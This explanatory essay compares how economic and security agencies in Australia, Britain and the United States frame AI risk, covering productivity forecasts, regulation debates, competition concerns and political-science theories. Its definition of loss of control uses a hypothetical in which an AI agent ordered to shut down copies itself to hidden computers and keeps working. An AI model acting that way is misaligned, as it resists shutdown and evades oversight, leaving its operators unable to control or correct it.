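# How economic agencies and security agencies frame the risks of AI

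## What economic and security agencies are asked to do, and what they publish

Two groups of government agencies with different jobs write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Economic agencies are finance ministries, productivity bodies, economic advisers, competition regulators and central banks. Security agencies are defence ministries, intelligence services and government cyber agencies. Both groups have published on AI in the United States, Britain and Australia, often about the same systems. They frame the risks differently, meaning that they differ on what is at risk, what the cause is and what remedy follows.

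How a government understands the risks of AI affects which policies it will want. Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises on economic reform, has warned chiefly of rules that would slow the use of AI, and a government that agrees will want fewer new rules. In a 2025 speech, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised the risk that AI systems might evade human control. Governments that share this concern will want tests, emergency plans and perhaps limits on what developers may release. Both accounts could be right, but a minister drafting a single bill still has to decide which concern to put first.

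### What each agency is for

The Productivity Commission is an unusually clear case because Parliament wrote its aims into law. Under section 8 of the Productivity Commission Act, commissioners must have regard to the need to raise productivity and to reduce regulation of industry where that fits the government's social and economic goals. The Commission's *How we operate* lists eight such considerations, including regional employment, ecologically sustainable industry and the interests of the community generally. Neither national security nor disaster is on the list, though commissioners could read the community's interests broadly enough to cover both. The government largely sets the work programme, and the Commission reports to Parliament through the Treasurer. But the Governor-General appoints commissioners for fixed periods, and they reach their own findings.

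For an economic agency, failure means lost growth, either because a reform was not made or because a rule cost more than the harm it prevented. These losses, which include products that firms never launch, can be very large, but nobody sees them happen and parliaments do not hold inquiries into them.

Other economic agencies try to prevent different failures. A competition regulator fails when a few firms gain the power to raise prices or shut out rivals. A finance ministry tries to prevent recession and ruined public finances, and its minister answers to voters for both. Central banks usually have some independence from ministers. They answer for banking crises as well as inflation, so they have a professional interest in rare disasters that spread quickly. The term "economic agency" therefore covers institutions with quite different concerns.

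MI5's *Law and Governance* summarises the service's functions under the Security Service Act 1989. MI5 protects national security against threats such as espionage, terrorism and sabotage, safeguards the country's economic well-being against threats from people overseas, and helps the police with serious crime. It works under the Home Secretary, who personally signs its most intrusive warrants. Judicial commissioners review those warrants, and a parliamentary committee scrutinises the service. Every specific threat MI5 lists has a human adversary behind it. An AI system that escaped its operators' control with nobody directing it would fall under the general duty to protect national security, but not under any of the named examples.

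The typical failure of an intelligence service is to miss a surprise attack. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the commander of the US Pacific Fleet had received a war warning and several other signs of Japanese preparation, but the Navy did much the same on 7 December as it had the day before. Missing an attack may end an analyst's career, while warning of one that never comes usually does less damage. Productivity economists face nearly the opposite incentive. The contrast has limits, since people stop listening to officials who warn about everything. In its Annual Threat Assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) cautioned against thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States.

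Defence ministries fear defeat, or a rival's lead that makes defeat likely, so slow adoption of AI can seem as dangerous to a general as to a productivity economist. Cyber agencies, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), worry that a hospital or water company will suddenly stop working.

### What they publish

The two groups write in different forms, and the form settles in advance some of what a document can contain.

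| Form | Usual publisher | Purpose | What the form tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry report | Productivity body | Recommends reforms after public submissions | Harms that nobody can yet document; secret evidence |
| Economic forecast | Finance ministry, central bank, economic adviser | Gives a central path for output, jobs and prices | Rare events far from that path |
| Market study | Competition regulator | Examines how firms compete and whether customers suffer | Harm to people outside the market |
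| Threat assessment | Intelligence service | Judges what an adversary or hazard could do, and how likely it is | The cost of remedies; secret evidence |
| Strategy | A ministry or the whole government | Sets goals and hands out tasks | Doubts about the goals; disputes between departments |
| Annual speech | Head of an agency | Tells the public what worries the agency most | Method, numbers and most of the evidence |

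The inquiry report is the most open of the six. The Productivity Commission conducts inquiries at the government's request and also starts its own research. It holds hearings and releases interim findings, so outsiders can follow how the evidence led to its advice. This method favours harms that people can document, such as a firm's compliance costs, over catastrophes that have not happened and so have left no data to submit.

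Congress requires American intelligence agencies to publish a threat assessment every year. In the March 2026 edition, the analysts concentrated on threats over the next year and expressed likelihood in words such as "probably" and "almost certainly". The section on AI called it essential that humans keep control of AI, but did not describe how they might lose it or estimate the odds. Dangers that might take five years to develop mostly fall outside a one-year assessment, and it is not the agencies' job to weigh the cost of prevention.

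The Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, used stronger language about AI in her prepared remarks for the Senate than the written threat assessment does in its section on AI. The remarks, which the ODNI published in *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), refer to machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". Yet in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) also reminded viewers that she was conveying the intelligence community's assessment, so it is unclear whether the stronger wording reflects a considered judgement or only a speechwriter's preference.

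Strategies mix the concerns of economic and security agencies. The U.S. federal government's *AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with removing red tape. It later assigns the Pentagon's research agency a programme on AI control, on the grounds that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. A plan like this is a compromise among departments, so readers cannot safely attribute any one sentence to the Treasury or the Pentagon.

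Security agencies publish only part of their analysis. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal National Security Risk Assessment. In an earlier edition, ministers explained that they leave out some information for reasons of national security or commercial confidentiality. The US National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more information in a classified setting.

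Omissions and hedging in these documents are therefore weak evidence that analysts have stopped worrying about a threat. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that the American assessment left out disinformation, and a commentary in The National Interest (2026) criticized hedging about adversaries' ongoing cyber operations. The analysts may have been protecting a source, and Gabbard told senators that the assessment followed the priorities of the President's National Security Strategy.

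Sometimes the material missing from one document is in another. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from the Cabinet Office, Jarvis (2026) responded to a question about adding AI loss-of-control scenarios to the next risk register. He pointed out that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The register concentrates on acute emergencies, while the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers long-term challenges such as AI, so someone who searched only the list of emergencies would have missed this material.

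A published warning is more informative than the absence of one because officials chose to release it, but they may have done so with their budget in mind. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC publicised its head's warning that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, along with a call for urgent investment in resilience. The warning may well be sound, but it also supports the agency's case for spending on cyber security, which is its own remit.

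### Three terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it was released in March 2023 but is not one now, so a rule written for "frontier models" covers different systems each year.

Catastrophic risk means a chance, often small, of harm on the scale of mass death, collapse of essential systems or worse. Using AI to disable a large city's water supply for weeks would be catastrophic, but using it to empty a thousand bank accounts would not, however much the victims lost. British planners already consider harm on this scale. *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that the July 2026 register added attacks on water and digital infrastructure, among other cyber scenarios, and that some of the new scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties.

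Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain it. Suppose a company orders an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to shut down, but the agent copies itself to computers the company cannot find and carries on working. If staff notice within the hour and switch the agent off, the company has had an incident but kept control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) described loss of control more broadly, as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight, whether or not people can regain it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised by ASIS International, a security professionals' association, groups loss of control, as a hypothesised risk, with faulty code and false answers. Because definitions differ, two agencies can disagree about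 whether loss of control has ever happened.

### The institutes in between

AI safety and security institutes, government bodies that test frontier models and study their risks, do not belong fully to either group. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency in the Commerce Department, an economic ministry. But the 2025 Action Plan assigned it security work. CAISI was to evaluate Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to join the intelligence agencies in collecting and sharing intelligence on foreign frontier projects.

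In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), said Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and argued that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess their own systems. The institute developed within the science and technology department, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham merged with the business department in July 2026 (*Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, Civil Service World, 2026). Two months later, Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers had admitted parts of the old department still had not been reassigned.

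The institute has nonetheless dealt directly with the centre of government. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would also be security adviser to the AI Taskforce. In November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham, and Downing Street published the letter the next day. The institute's specialists study AI models, whereas intelligence officers study adversaries and competition economists study markets. The specialists fail if a model's dangerous ability goes unnoticed until after its release.

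### Two theories of how office shapes opinion

The political scientist Graham Allison used the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to develop the best-known account of how officials' jobs affect their judgement. He objected to treating a government as one person with one set of aims. He argued that policy comes out of bargaining among officials who each see a different side of the same problem, and he called this account bureaucratic politics. He summed up part of the idea in the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit". When Congress examined the B-36 bomber after the Second World War, two officials took the positions everyone expected of them. A leading admiral called the bomber a bad gamble with national security, while the civilian head of the Air Force praised its power to strike distant targets from American soil.

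This pattern arises because an organisation recruits certain kinds of people, feeds them selected information, promotes those who serve its mission, and hears most from its own clients and allies. Allison thought an official's post was a highly reliable guide to their stance on questions such as budgets and weapons purchases. He allowed that personality and past commitments also matter, and warned that documents rarely record the bargaining among officials. Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined each part of the theory in *Rethinking Allison's Models* and concluded that it needed substantial reformulation.

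The theory of bureaucratic politics predicts that each agency will name as the main risk of AI the one its own powers address. Productivity bodies would worry about heavy regulation, competition regulators about dominant firms, and intelligence services about hostile states. Each agency's emphasis would also stay the same under a new minister, because the agency's role would not change. A finance minister who pressed for action on loss of control, with no bank, budget or market at stake, would count against the theory. The prediction has to come before the evidence, because an ingenious reader can later find a departmental interest behind almost any position.

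Securitisation theory focuses more on what officials say than on where they work. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave its standard statement in 1998. Buzan and Wæver belonged to the Copenhagen School, which rejected the idea that security is objectively given, as Critical Legal Thinking explained in *Key Concept* (2025). In their account, as *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* describes it, a political actor makes a "securitising move" by presenting something as a threat to the existence of a thing people value, such as a nation, and using that claim to justify urgent and exceptional measures. The move succeeds if the audience accepts it, and the issue then escapes ordinary politics, with its consultations, budget limits and parliamentary delay. Some later scholars doubt that normal and exceptional politics can be separated so clearly, and look for securitisation in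 routine practice as well as in speeches.

*Existential security* (Hobson, 2023) discusses "macro-securitisation", in which the thing under threat may be the planet or all of humanity rather than a nation. The term fits the more alarming accounts of losing control of AI fairly well.

Securitisation theory predicts secrecy, emergency powers and exemptions from the usual cost tests once officials persuade an audience that AI threatens survival. If officials use such language for years and governments respond with consultations and ordinary bills, either the attempt to persuade has failed or the theory explains little. The theory does not predict caution about AI, because officials who describe a rival's lead in AI as the threat to survival can use the same argument to justify building faster. Zeng (2021) argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* that Beijing was securitising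 AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public.

Similar language about AI does not reliably indicate similar policy. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared the United States, the European Union and China and found that all three invoked safety, risk and accountability but had fundamentally different rules. They attributed the difference to distinct institutional logics. Their study compared jurisdictions, but the finding may also hold for agencies within one government.

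The two theories differ most clearly when a finance ministry calls AI a threat to national survival. A reader of Allison would look for what the ministry itself has at stake, perhaps the banks it would have to rescue. A reader of Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde would ask whether anyone believed the claim and which ordinary procedures the government then set aside.

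## Productivity bodies and economic advisers: slow adoption and heavy regulation as the main risks

Economists who advise governments on growth were worried about productivity before AI arrived. Productivity growth has been slowing around the world since the mid-2000s, and Australia's growth in the decade to 2020 was the slowest in 60 years. If AI can reverse this slowdown, each year that firms delay using it leaves people poorer than they could have been. On this view, the main danger is that governments will slow the technology while trying to prevent harm.

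Two official documents make this case in detail. Australia's Treasurer ordered the inquiry behind the first, the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), to find reforms that would raise productivity. The second, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), is by the Council of Economic Advisers, the White House body that advises the President on economic policy. Unlike the independent Commission, the Council ends its paper by defending the President's programme, so its paper is weaker evidence of what economists would conclude without political influence.

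### How the Commission arrived at A$116 billion

Multifactor productivity, the usual measure of technical progress, is the output gained from the same labour and capital. The Productivity Commission reviewed estimates of AI's contribution to it over a decade, which ranged from 0.5% to 13%. The economist Daron Acemoglu produced the lowest estimate, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel produced the highest by comparing AI with earlier technological revolutions. The Commission thinks a gain above 2.3% is likely, a figure it reached by changing two assumptions in Acemoglu's calculation.

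Acemoglu relied on Hulten's theorem, under which the productivity gain for a whole economy equals the share of the economy that a technology affects multiplied by the gain in that share. He began with an estimate that AI could help with 20% of tasks and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those, so AI would affect 4.6% of economic activity. He put the gain in the affected part at 11.5%, which makes the productivity gain for the whole economy 0.53%.

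The Productivity Commission kept Acemoglu's estimate that 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, but thought his estimate that 23% of those would be profitable to automate was too low. He had taken the 23% from a study of computer vision at 2022 prices, in which each firm had to build its own system. Computing costs have been falling by about 22% a year, which would raise the profitable share to 50% within a decade. Many firms also rent ready-made models. The computer vision study found that 88% of tasks would be profitable to automate if a single system were shared across the United States. The Commission assumed that half of adoption would involve custom systems, with 50% of tasks profitable, and half ready-made ones, with 90% profitable. The average is 70%, and 70% of the exposed 20% is 14% of all tasks.

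The other change was to count the capital that AI saves as well as the labour. Trials suggest that AI cuts the labour needed for an exposed task by about 21.5% on average, with larger savings on easy tasks than on hard ones. Acemoglu counted only the saving in labour. Since labour receives about half of the income from production, a 21.5% saving in labour raises multifactor productivity by about half as much. The Commission replied that AI often saves equipment and office space too. If eight programmers can do the work of ten, the firm also needs eight laptops instead of ten. The Commission assumed that half of uses would save only labour and half would save capital as well, which gives an average gain of 16.4%.

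| Step in the calculation | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could help with | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those where using AI pays | 23% | 70% |
| Share of the economy affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in the affected share | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Multifactor productivity gain over a decade | 0.53% | 2.3% |

The Productivity Commission converted this into labour productivity by dividing 2.3% by labour's share of national income, 0.53, which gave about 4.3%. Output per worker rises by more than multifactor productivity because firms invest in more capital when returns improve. Australia's gross domestic product (GDP) was A$2.67 trillion in 2023–24, so a 4.3% increase comes to about A$116 billion, or A$4,400 a person.

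The formula implies that by the end of the decade the country would be producing A$116 billion more each year than it would have without AI. The Commission describes this as extra GDP "over the next decade", which sounds like a ten-year total and therefore a smaller gain.

Most of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and the Productivity Commission's comes from adoption, which the Commission assumed would be roughly three times as high. Its two half-and-half splits are judgements rather than measurements. The same formula would give about 1.1% if all adoption involved custom systems that saved only labour, and about 3.9% if it all involved ready-made systems that also saved capital. The Commission calls its choices conservative and repeatedly says that the uncertainty is considerable. Much of the evidence on individual tasks came from older models, which probably makes the estimate too low,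 but displaced workers moving into less productive industries or slow adoption by firms could make it too high.

The A$116 billion figure does not account for harms from AI, such as criminals using it to steal more from pensioners or a faulty system wrongly cutting off someone's benefits.

### The argument against regulating early

The Productivity Commission acknowledges in its modelling appendix that it could not estimate the effect of AI policy directly, so it offers the value of AI as a benchmark. It does not claim that Australia would lose the whole A$116 billion under bad regulation. Its advice on regulation therefore depends on a separate argument.

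The case against heavy regulation begins with the claim that few of AI's risks are wholly new. People faked images and manipulated public opinion long before AI, though AI lets them do both more cheaply and on a larger scale. Heavy energy use and copyright infringement also predate AI. On this view, existing law probably addresses the old harms already, and regulators should concentrate on the risk that AI adds. For example, a law that bans hiring discrimination by any method applies whether an employer discriminates through reckless use of AI or by reading applications and throwing some away.

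The Productivity Commission wants agencies to check whether existing law already covers a harm before anyone proposes a new law. In these checks, called gap analyses, reviewers would ask how people use AI in a particular field and whether those uses raise the risk of serious harm. They would then ask who could reduce the risk, and whether better enforcement or an amendment would be enough.

The Australian Treasury has completed a gap analysis of consumer law. According to the Productivity Commission, Treasury found that the legal definition of "manufacturer" may need amending to clarify what each business in an AI supply chain owes consumers. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, found a similar problem in its own statute but judged the law largely adequate. The Commission recommends the TGA's review as a template. Treasury and the TGA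 both found problems that lawyers can fix in a few clauses, which supports the Commission's belief that much of the work is modest.

Where a gap does exist, the Commission prefers technology-neutral regulation, meaning rules aimed at a harm, whatever technology causes it. In 2024 Parliament made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. AI had made such fakes easy to produce, but the offence applies however they are made. Rules aimed at one technology can go out of date and leave loopholes for people who cause the same harm by other means. They can also discourage firms from adopting a new tool even when the old one is no safer.

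AI-specific law is then a last resort, for cases in which governments cannot adapt existing law and a technology-neutral rule would not work. The Productivity Commission accepts that such cases exist in other fields. Australia requires each imported vehicle model to meet design rules before anyone may drive it on the roads, because the government decided that general law could not deal adequately with dangerous defects. The Commission seems to concede more here than it intends, since people who want governments to test frontier models before release are asking for something quite similar.

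The Commission also regards some loss of innovation as an unavoidable result of protecting consumers, so it wants governments to provide that protection with as little loss as possible. Even the prospect of regulation can delay investment if firms wait to see the rules. MYOB, a business software company, asked the inquiry for clarity about planned AI rules. Montu, a healthcare company, said that unclear guidelines had made people hesitate to adopt AI. But Montu also said that an absence of clear regulation "creates risks of its own", so its evidence supports clear rules at least as well as it supports few rules.

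The Productivity Commission used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, as evidence that regulation can do serious economic damage. It cites studies that found that, relative to the United States, European firms cut the data they stored by 26% and investment in technology ventures fell by 24%. Profits at data-intensive European firms fell by 1.9 percentage points. Another study found that the number of new apps entering the global market halved. One survey found that the transition cost firms with at least 5,000 employees more than US$3 million on average, and smaller firms bore a proportionally heavier burden.

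The Commission acknowledges in a note that most of the studies cover only a short period, and that the effects may have faded as firms adapted. It adds that changes in market concentration may explain some, but not all, of the results, and that comparisons with the United States may understate the damage because many American firms also had to comply with the GDPR.

These studies also measure the GDPR's economic harm but not how well it protected privacy, which was its purpose. The disappearance of half the new apps is a loss only to the extent that people would have been better off with them, and some of those apps may have made money by misusing personal data. The studies are decent evidence that a broad digital law can deter investment, but they don't establish whether the GDPR was worth having. They provide even less evidence about a law on frontier models, which would apply to a handful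 of very large companies.

The Productivity Commission applied its reasoning to a September 2024 government proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. The proposal would have required developers and users to follow set procedures for testing, risk management and transparency. The Commission thought these procedures were sensible as voluntary guidance, particularly for small firms without their own risk procedures, but it had three objections to making them compulsory.

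The Commission's first objection was that the proposed guardrails covered every high-risk use and took no account of what existing law already did. Its second was that the government had suggested treating all general-purpose models above some technical threshold as high-risk without specifying the threshold. The Commission feared that this would capture ordinary tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Its third was that the guardrails regulated procedures instead of outcomes, so a company could complete all the paperwork and still cause harm. Makers of medical devices would also have to do similar paperwork twice.

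In August 2025 the interim version of the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) recommended that the government pause the guardrails until the gap analyses were complete. By the final report the government had abandoned the guardrails as its first response, and the Commission welcomed the decision. The Commission also surveyed the 38 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and found no agreed approach that Australia could simply copy. Jurisdictions with broad AI laws accounted for about 35% of the OECD's GDP.

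### Loss of control and biological attack

The Productivity Commission mentions loss of control and biological attack once each in its chapter on AI, in a list of harms it took from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the science. The list puts biological and chemical attacks under malicious use, along with fake content, and loss of control under malfunction, along with bias and unreliability. The Commission does not return to either subject in the chapter's remaining 14 pages.

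Immediately after the list, the Commission reports that some people who made submissions feared AI would help terrorists, while others feared it was developing faster than regulators could respond. The Commission then concludes that these examples involve AI making existing risks worse, without creating wholly new ones. That reasonably describes fraud or biased hiring, but the Commission does not consider whether it also describes an AI system that its operators cannot shut down.

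The Treasurer's instructions partly explain the omission. He had asked for reforms that would raise productivity, with measurable benefits where possible, and such an inquiry would not normally cover biological weapons. The Productivity Commission also noted that the government had just set up an AI Safety Institute to monitor and test emerging AI technologies and share what it learned about their risks. Commissioners may have thought it best to leave the worst dangers to specialists, but they did not say so, and their recommendations apply to all kinds of AI.

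The Commission's method is hard to apply to loss of control over AI. Reviewers are meant to measure the risk that AI adds to the status quo, but here AI accounts for all of the risk. Each review goes to the agency with expertise in the relevant use, but an escaped system might have no particular use. Australia also has no AI-specific statute, so no department has an obvious text to start from. A technology-neutral law would be difficult to write because AI is part of the definition of the harm. Under the Commission's own test, loss of control might therefore be one of the few cases that justify AI-specific law. Deciding how much to spend on prevention would still require estimating the cost of a catastrophe that has never happened.

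### The critics and the Commission's reply

The most direct criticism of this method came in September 2025, when the Gradient Institute, an independent Australian research charity, responded to the interim report. Its submission, *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025), argues that the advice would stay the same if "AI" in the recommendations were replaced with a new but well-understood technology, such as a new form of transport. Gradient concluded that the Commission had assumed, without argument, that AI is a conventional technology.

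Gradient Institute accepted the standard approach for older AI, such as the credit-scoring models banks have used for decades, but argued that three of its assumptions fail for the most advanced general-purpose systems. A gap analysis takes time, and nobody can predict whether these systems' capabilities will change slowly or extremely fast. The approach requires reviewers to examine one use at a time, but people keep finding uses for general-purpose models that no reviewer anticipated. Regulators also have to judge how dangerous a system is when even its developers understand little about how it works inside.

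The Commission could reply that its advice is meant to suit any technology, because that is what neutrality means. This would answer the substitution exercise but not the problem of speed. The TGA's review, the Commission's model of good practice, covered a single piece of legislation. The 2024–25 budget funded it, the findings appeared in 2025, and the TGA then proposed further consultation during 2025 and 2026. A process of about two years may be adequate for medical software, but it would be much too slow for a danger that arrived with one new model.

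Gradient Institute asked for a national scientific body to study AI's capabilities and risks, so that ministers could act on better information. It did not demand broad mandatory rules straight away. The new AI Safety Institute partly meets this request, and the Commission welcomes its help with gap analyses in the final report. But the Commission's chapter on AI does not name Gradient or respond to its argument that advanced AI is an exception.

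A second submission criticised the interim report for putting a figure on the benefits of AI, A$116 billion, but none on the harms. In *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, written for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) said economists could estimate the harms by multiplying three quantities: how widely organisations use AI for important decisions, how often those systems fail or people misuse them, and how much damage results. The Commission used the same kind of calculation for the benefits.

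Australians reported losing A$2.7 billion to scams in 2023 and just over A$2 billion in 2024. Davis and colleagues cited a report that AI had driven a rise of more than 25% in early 2025, and suggested that AI might be adding about A$500 million a year to these losses. They also described Robodebt, a government scheme that used a crude algorithm to issue debt notices to welfare recipients. Officials expected it to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but the government eventually paid A$2.4 billion to those affected. Robodebt did not use AI, as Davis and colleagues acknowledged, but it is still a good example of a forecast that counted the savings from automation and ignored what would happen if the system was wrong.

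The scam losses of A$500 million a year are less than half of one percent of the A$116 billion a year in gains that the Commission forecasts, so they do not overturn its forecast. Davis and colleagues read the A$116 billion as a total for the decade, which would make the losses about 4% of the average yearly gain, but the Commission's formula does not support that reading. The case for stronger regulation has to depend on harms that nobody has counted yet or that are hard to measure in money. The submission argues that some human rights violations cannot simply be offset by higher productivity.

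Davis and colleagues agreed that governments should prefer technology-neutral rules, but disagreed about the order of work. Because checking all of Australian law for gaps would be an enormous job, they proposed a quick review of the most serious risks while the government drafted a framework law. The law would supply default definitions, require reasonable steps to reduce risk, and presume that whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI is liable for its effects. They argued that delay would also prolong uncertainty for business, and that governments that wait for a crisis tend to legislate hastily and badly.

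They also doubted the evidence from Europe. They pointed out that the Commission had surveyed the costs of the GDPR without estimating the harms it had prevented, and that California remains a centre of innovation despite its own strict privacy rules. The first point is stronger than the second, because California is a single, unusual example whose technology industry was dominant long before those rules existed.

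In its final report, the Productivity Commission responded to the proposal for parallel work. It argued that if guardrails were drafted before the gap analyses were finished, it would be unclear how they fitted with other laws. It also argued that new, untested rules would create further uncertainty while firms waited for the courts to interpret them, and that a single liability rule would be unnecessary in some fields and insufficient in others. The Commission agreed that some AI-specific law might eventually be necessary. But the final report repeats the A$116 billion figure, and there is still no estimate of the losses AI might cause in either the AI chapter or the modelling appendix.

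The dispute over sequence depends largely on how quickly serious harm could appear. If it builds up gradually, the Commission's order of work has few drawbacks and avoids some bad law. If a new model could suddenly increase the danger, the country would be least protected during the months spent on review. The Commission did not estimate the chance of such a sudden increase.

### The American forecast and what it excludes

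In a recent paper, the Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could cause a second Great Divergence, like the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The Council presents Europe as a warning. The European Union's share of world GDP fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, and private investors put about US$50 billion into AI in the EU between 2013 and 2024, compared with more than US$470 billion in the United States. In this account, a country that is slow to adopt AI loses both income and standing relative to its rivals.

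The Council of Economic Advisers also treats regulation as an obstacle, arguing that too much of it raises costs and prices, weakens competition and discourages innovation. It estimates that the administration's deregulation could add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth for two decades, leaving the economy 6% to 17% larger by 2045. That estimate covers deregulation across the economy, so it does not show the benefit of lighter rules for AI. The Council also does not weigh it against the value of any protections the rules provided.

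The Council of Economic Advisers collected estimates of AI's effect on GDP instead of making its own. Acemoglu's is again near the bottom, with American GDP rising by 0.9% to 1.6% after ten years. Goldman Sachs expected a 7% increase worldwide over the same period. A working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimated 20% to 45% for the United States. For comparison, the Council cites a study implying that the information technology revolution raised American GDP by about 14%.

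These estimates all assume that AI can replace only some human labour. The Council of Economic Advisers defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as hypothetical AI that could perform every intellectual task a human can. It says the implications of AGI are important and deserve further study, but are "generally outside the scope of our current analysis". As its reason, it cites a 2001 paper in which the economist Robin Hanson calculated that AI able to do all human tasks would produce explosive growth and a world very unlike the present one.

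In an ordinary economy, extra machines become less useful once there are too few workers to run them. If machines can do all the work, that limit disappears, because owners can use the output to build more machines, which also serve as workers. Hanson's model gave growth of 45% a year or more. The Council of Economic Advisers lists this figure just below the Bank for International Settlements estimate of 20% to 45%, though it says in a note that the two measure different things. Growth of 45% a year for ten years would make an economy about 41 times its original size, compared with 1.45 times for total growth of 45% over the same period.

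The exclusion is defensible on methodological grounds. Economists estimate the effects of AI from past technologies and workplace trials, and neither is a good guide to a world in which human labour is no longer scarce. The Council was also more open about this limit than many forecasters are. But its range of estimates is conditional on AI remaining a partial substitute for people. The excluded case includes the largest possible gains and the systems most likely to escape human control, so leaving it out makes AI look both less valuable and less dangerous than it might turn out to be.

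This exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The Council of Economic Advisers observes that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aim to build AGI or something beyond it, and it counts investment in AI as a sign of American success. Part of that investment therefore funds work towards an outcome that the analysis excludes. The Council does consider AI that develops "agency", the ability to work as independently as humans do, but only as a reason AI might destroy more jobs than earlier technologies did. It does not discuss what would happen if such a system worked against its owners. The Productivity Commission's interim report had likewise described AGI as hypothetical, in a box of definitions.

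### Why the forecasts are hard to check

Productivity statistics cannot yet show whether these forecasts are right. The Council of Economic Advisers warned that productivity is a lagging indicator. Firms need years to reorganise around a new technology. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Much of the American productivity growth of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s.

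The Australian forecast works out at about 0.4 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year. Even if it had already begun, a gain so small could not be detected in one year's figures, because productivity growth also varies for many other reasons.

The Council therefore tracks earlier signs, such as AI investment, model performance and the number of firms using the models. The share of American firms that use AI to produce goods and services rose from less than 4% in 2023 to about 10% in September 2025. This increase is evidence that AI is spreading, but it doesn't measure how much more those firms produce as a result.

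The Council of Economic Advisers wrote that AI-related investment had raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, "seemingly ruling out the lowest few estimates" of AI's effect. But this figure measures spending on building AI, and the Council noted in a footnote that it came before any productivity gains from the investment. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for its computers. Acemoglu's low estimate was of what firms would gain from using AI, so the investment figure can neither confirm nor refute it.

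## Competition regulators: concentration of power in a few firms

The Productivity Commission's forecast relies on many firms renting ready-made AI models instead of building their own. Competition regulators worry about who will own those models. Developers of frontier models need specialised chips, large data centres, huge amounts of data and scarce engineers, and a few companies control much of the supply. Those companies could use that control to raise prices, copy rivals' ideas or decide who gets to compete.

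Competition regulators are economists and lawyers who want growth as much as the Productivity Commission does, but they see powerful firms as the main obstacle to it. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) cites the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, who argue that market power in AI harms people by raising the price of AI and also by lowering the wages of workers displaced by AI.

### How control of one market spreads to the next

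In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered five companies to provide documents about three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports the FTC staff's findings. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is the largest of the three and illustrates most of how such partnerships could concentrate power.

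OpenAI needed more computing power than it could afford. Microsoft invested US$13.75 billion in the company from 2019 to 2024, and OpenAI promised to spend billions on Microsoft's cloud service. FTC staff called this circular spending, because part of the investment returns to the investor as revenue. The arrangement also limits the investor's risk. One cloud company, whose name the FTC blacked out, noted that it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if its partner ran out of money.

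The deal also made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019. Leaving such a deal is expensive because the developer has committed its spending in advance and built its software around one provider's systems. Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI alone and in 2020 ranked it among the five most powerful publicly disclosed. After the deal, other developers that wanted computing capacity from Microsoft were buying from a company that would profit if OpenAI beat them.

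Microsoft also gained influence and information. It had a right to a share of OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at US$92 billion, and it had an observer on OpenAI's board until it gave up the seat in 2024. During a leadership crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all develop their own AI models, so each can learn from a partner it also competes with. At least one cloud company planned to train its models on its partner's output. At least one contract effectively prevented a developer from releasing a new model through its own service before the model reached the partner's cloud. The redactions hide which company did what.

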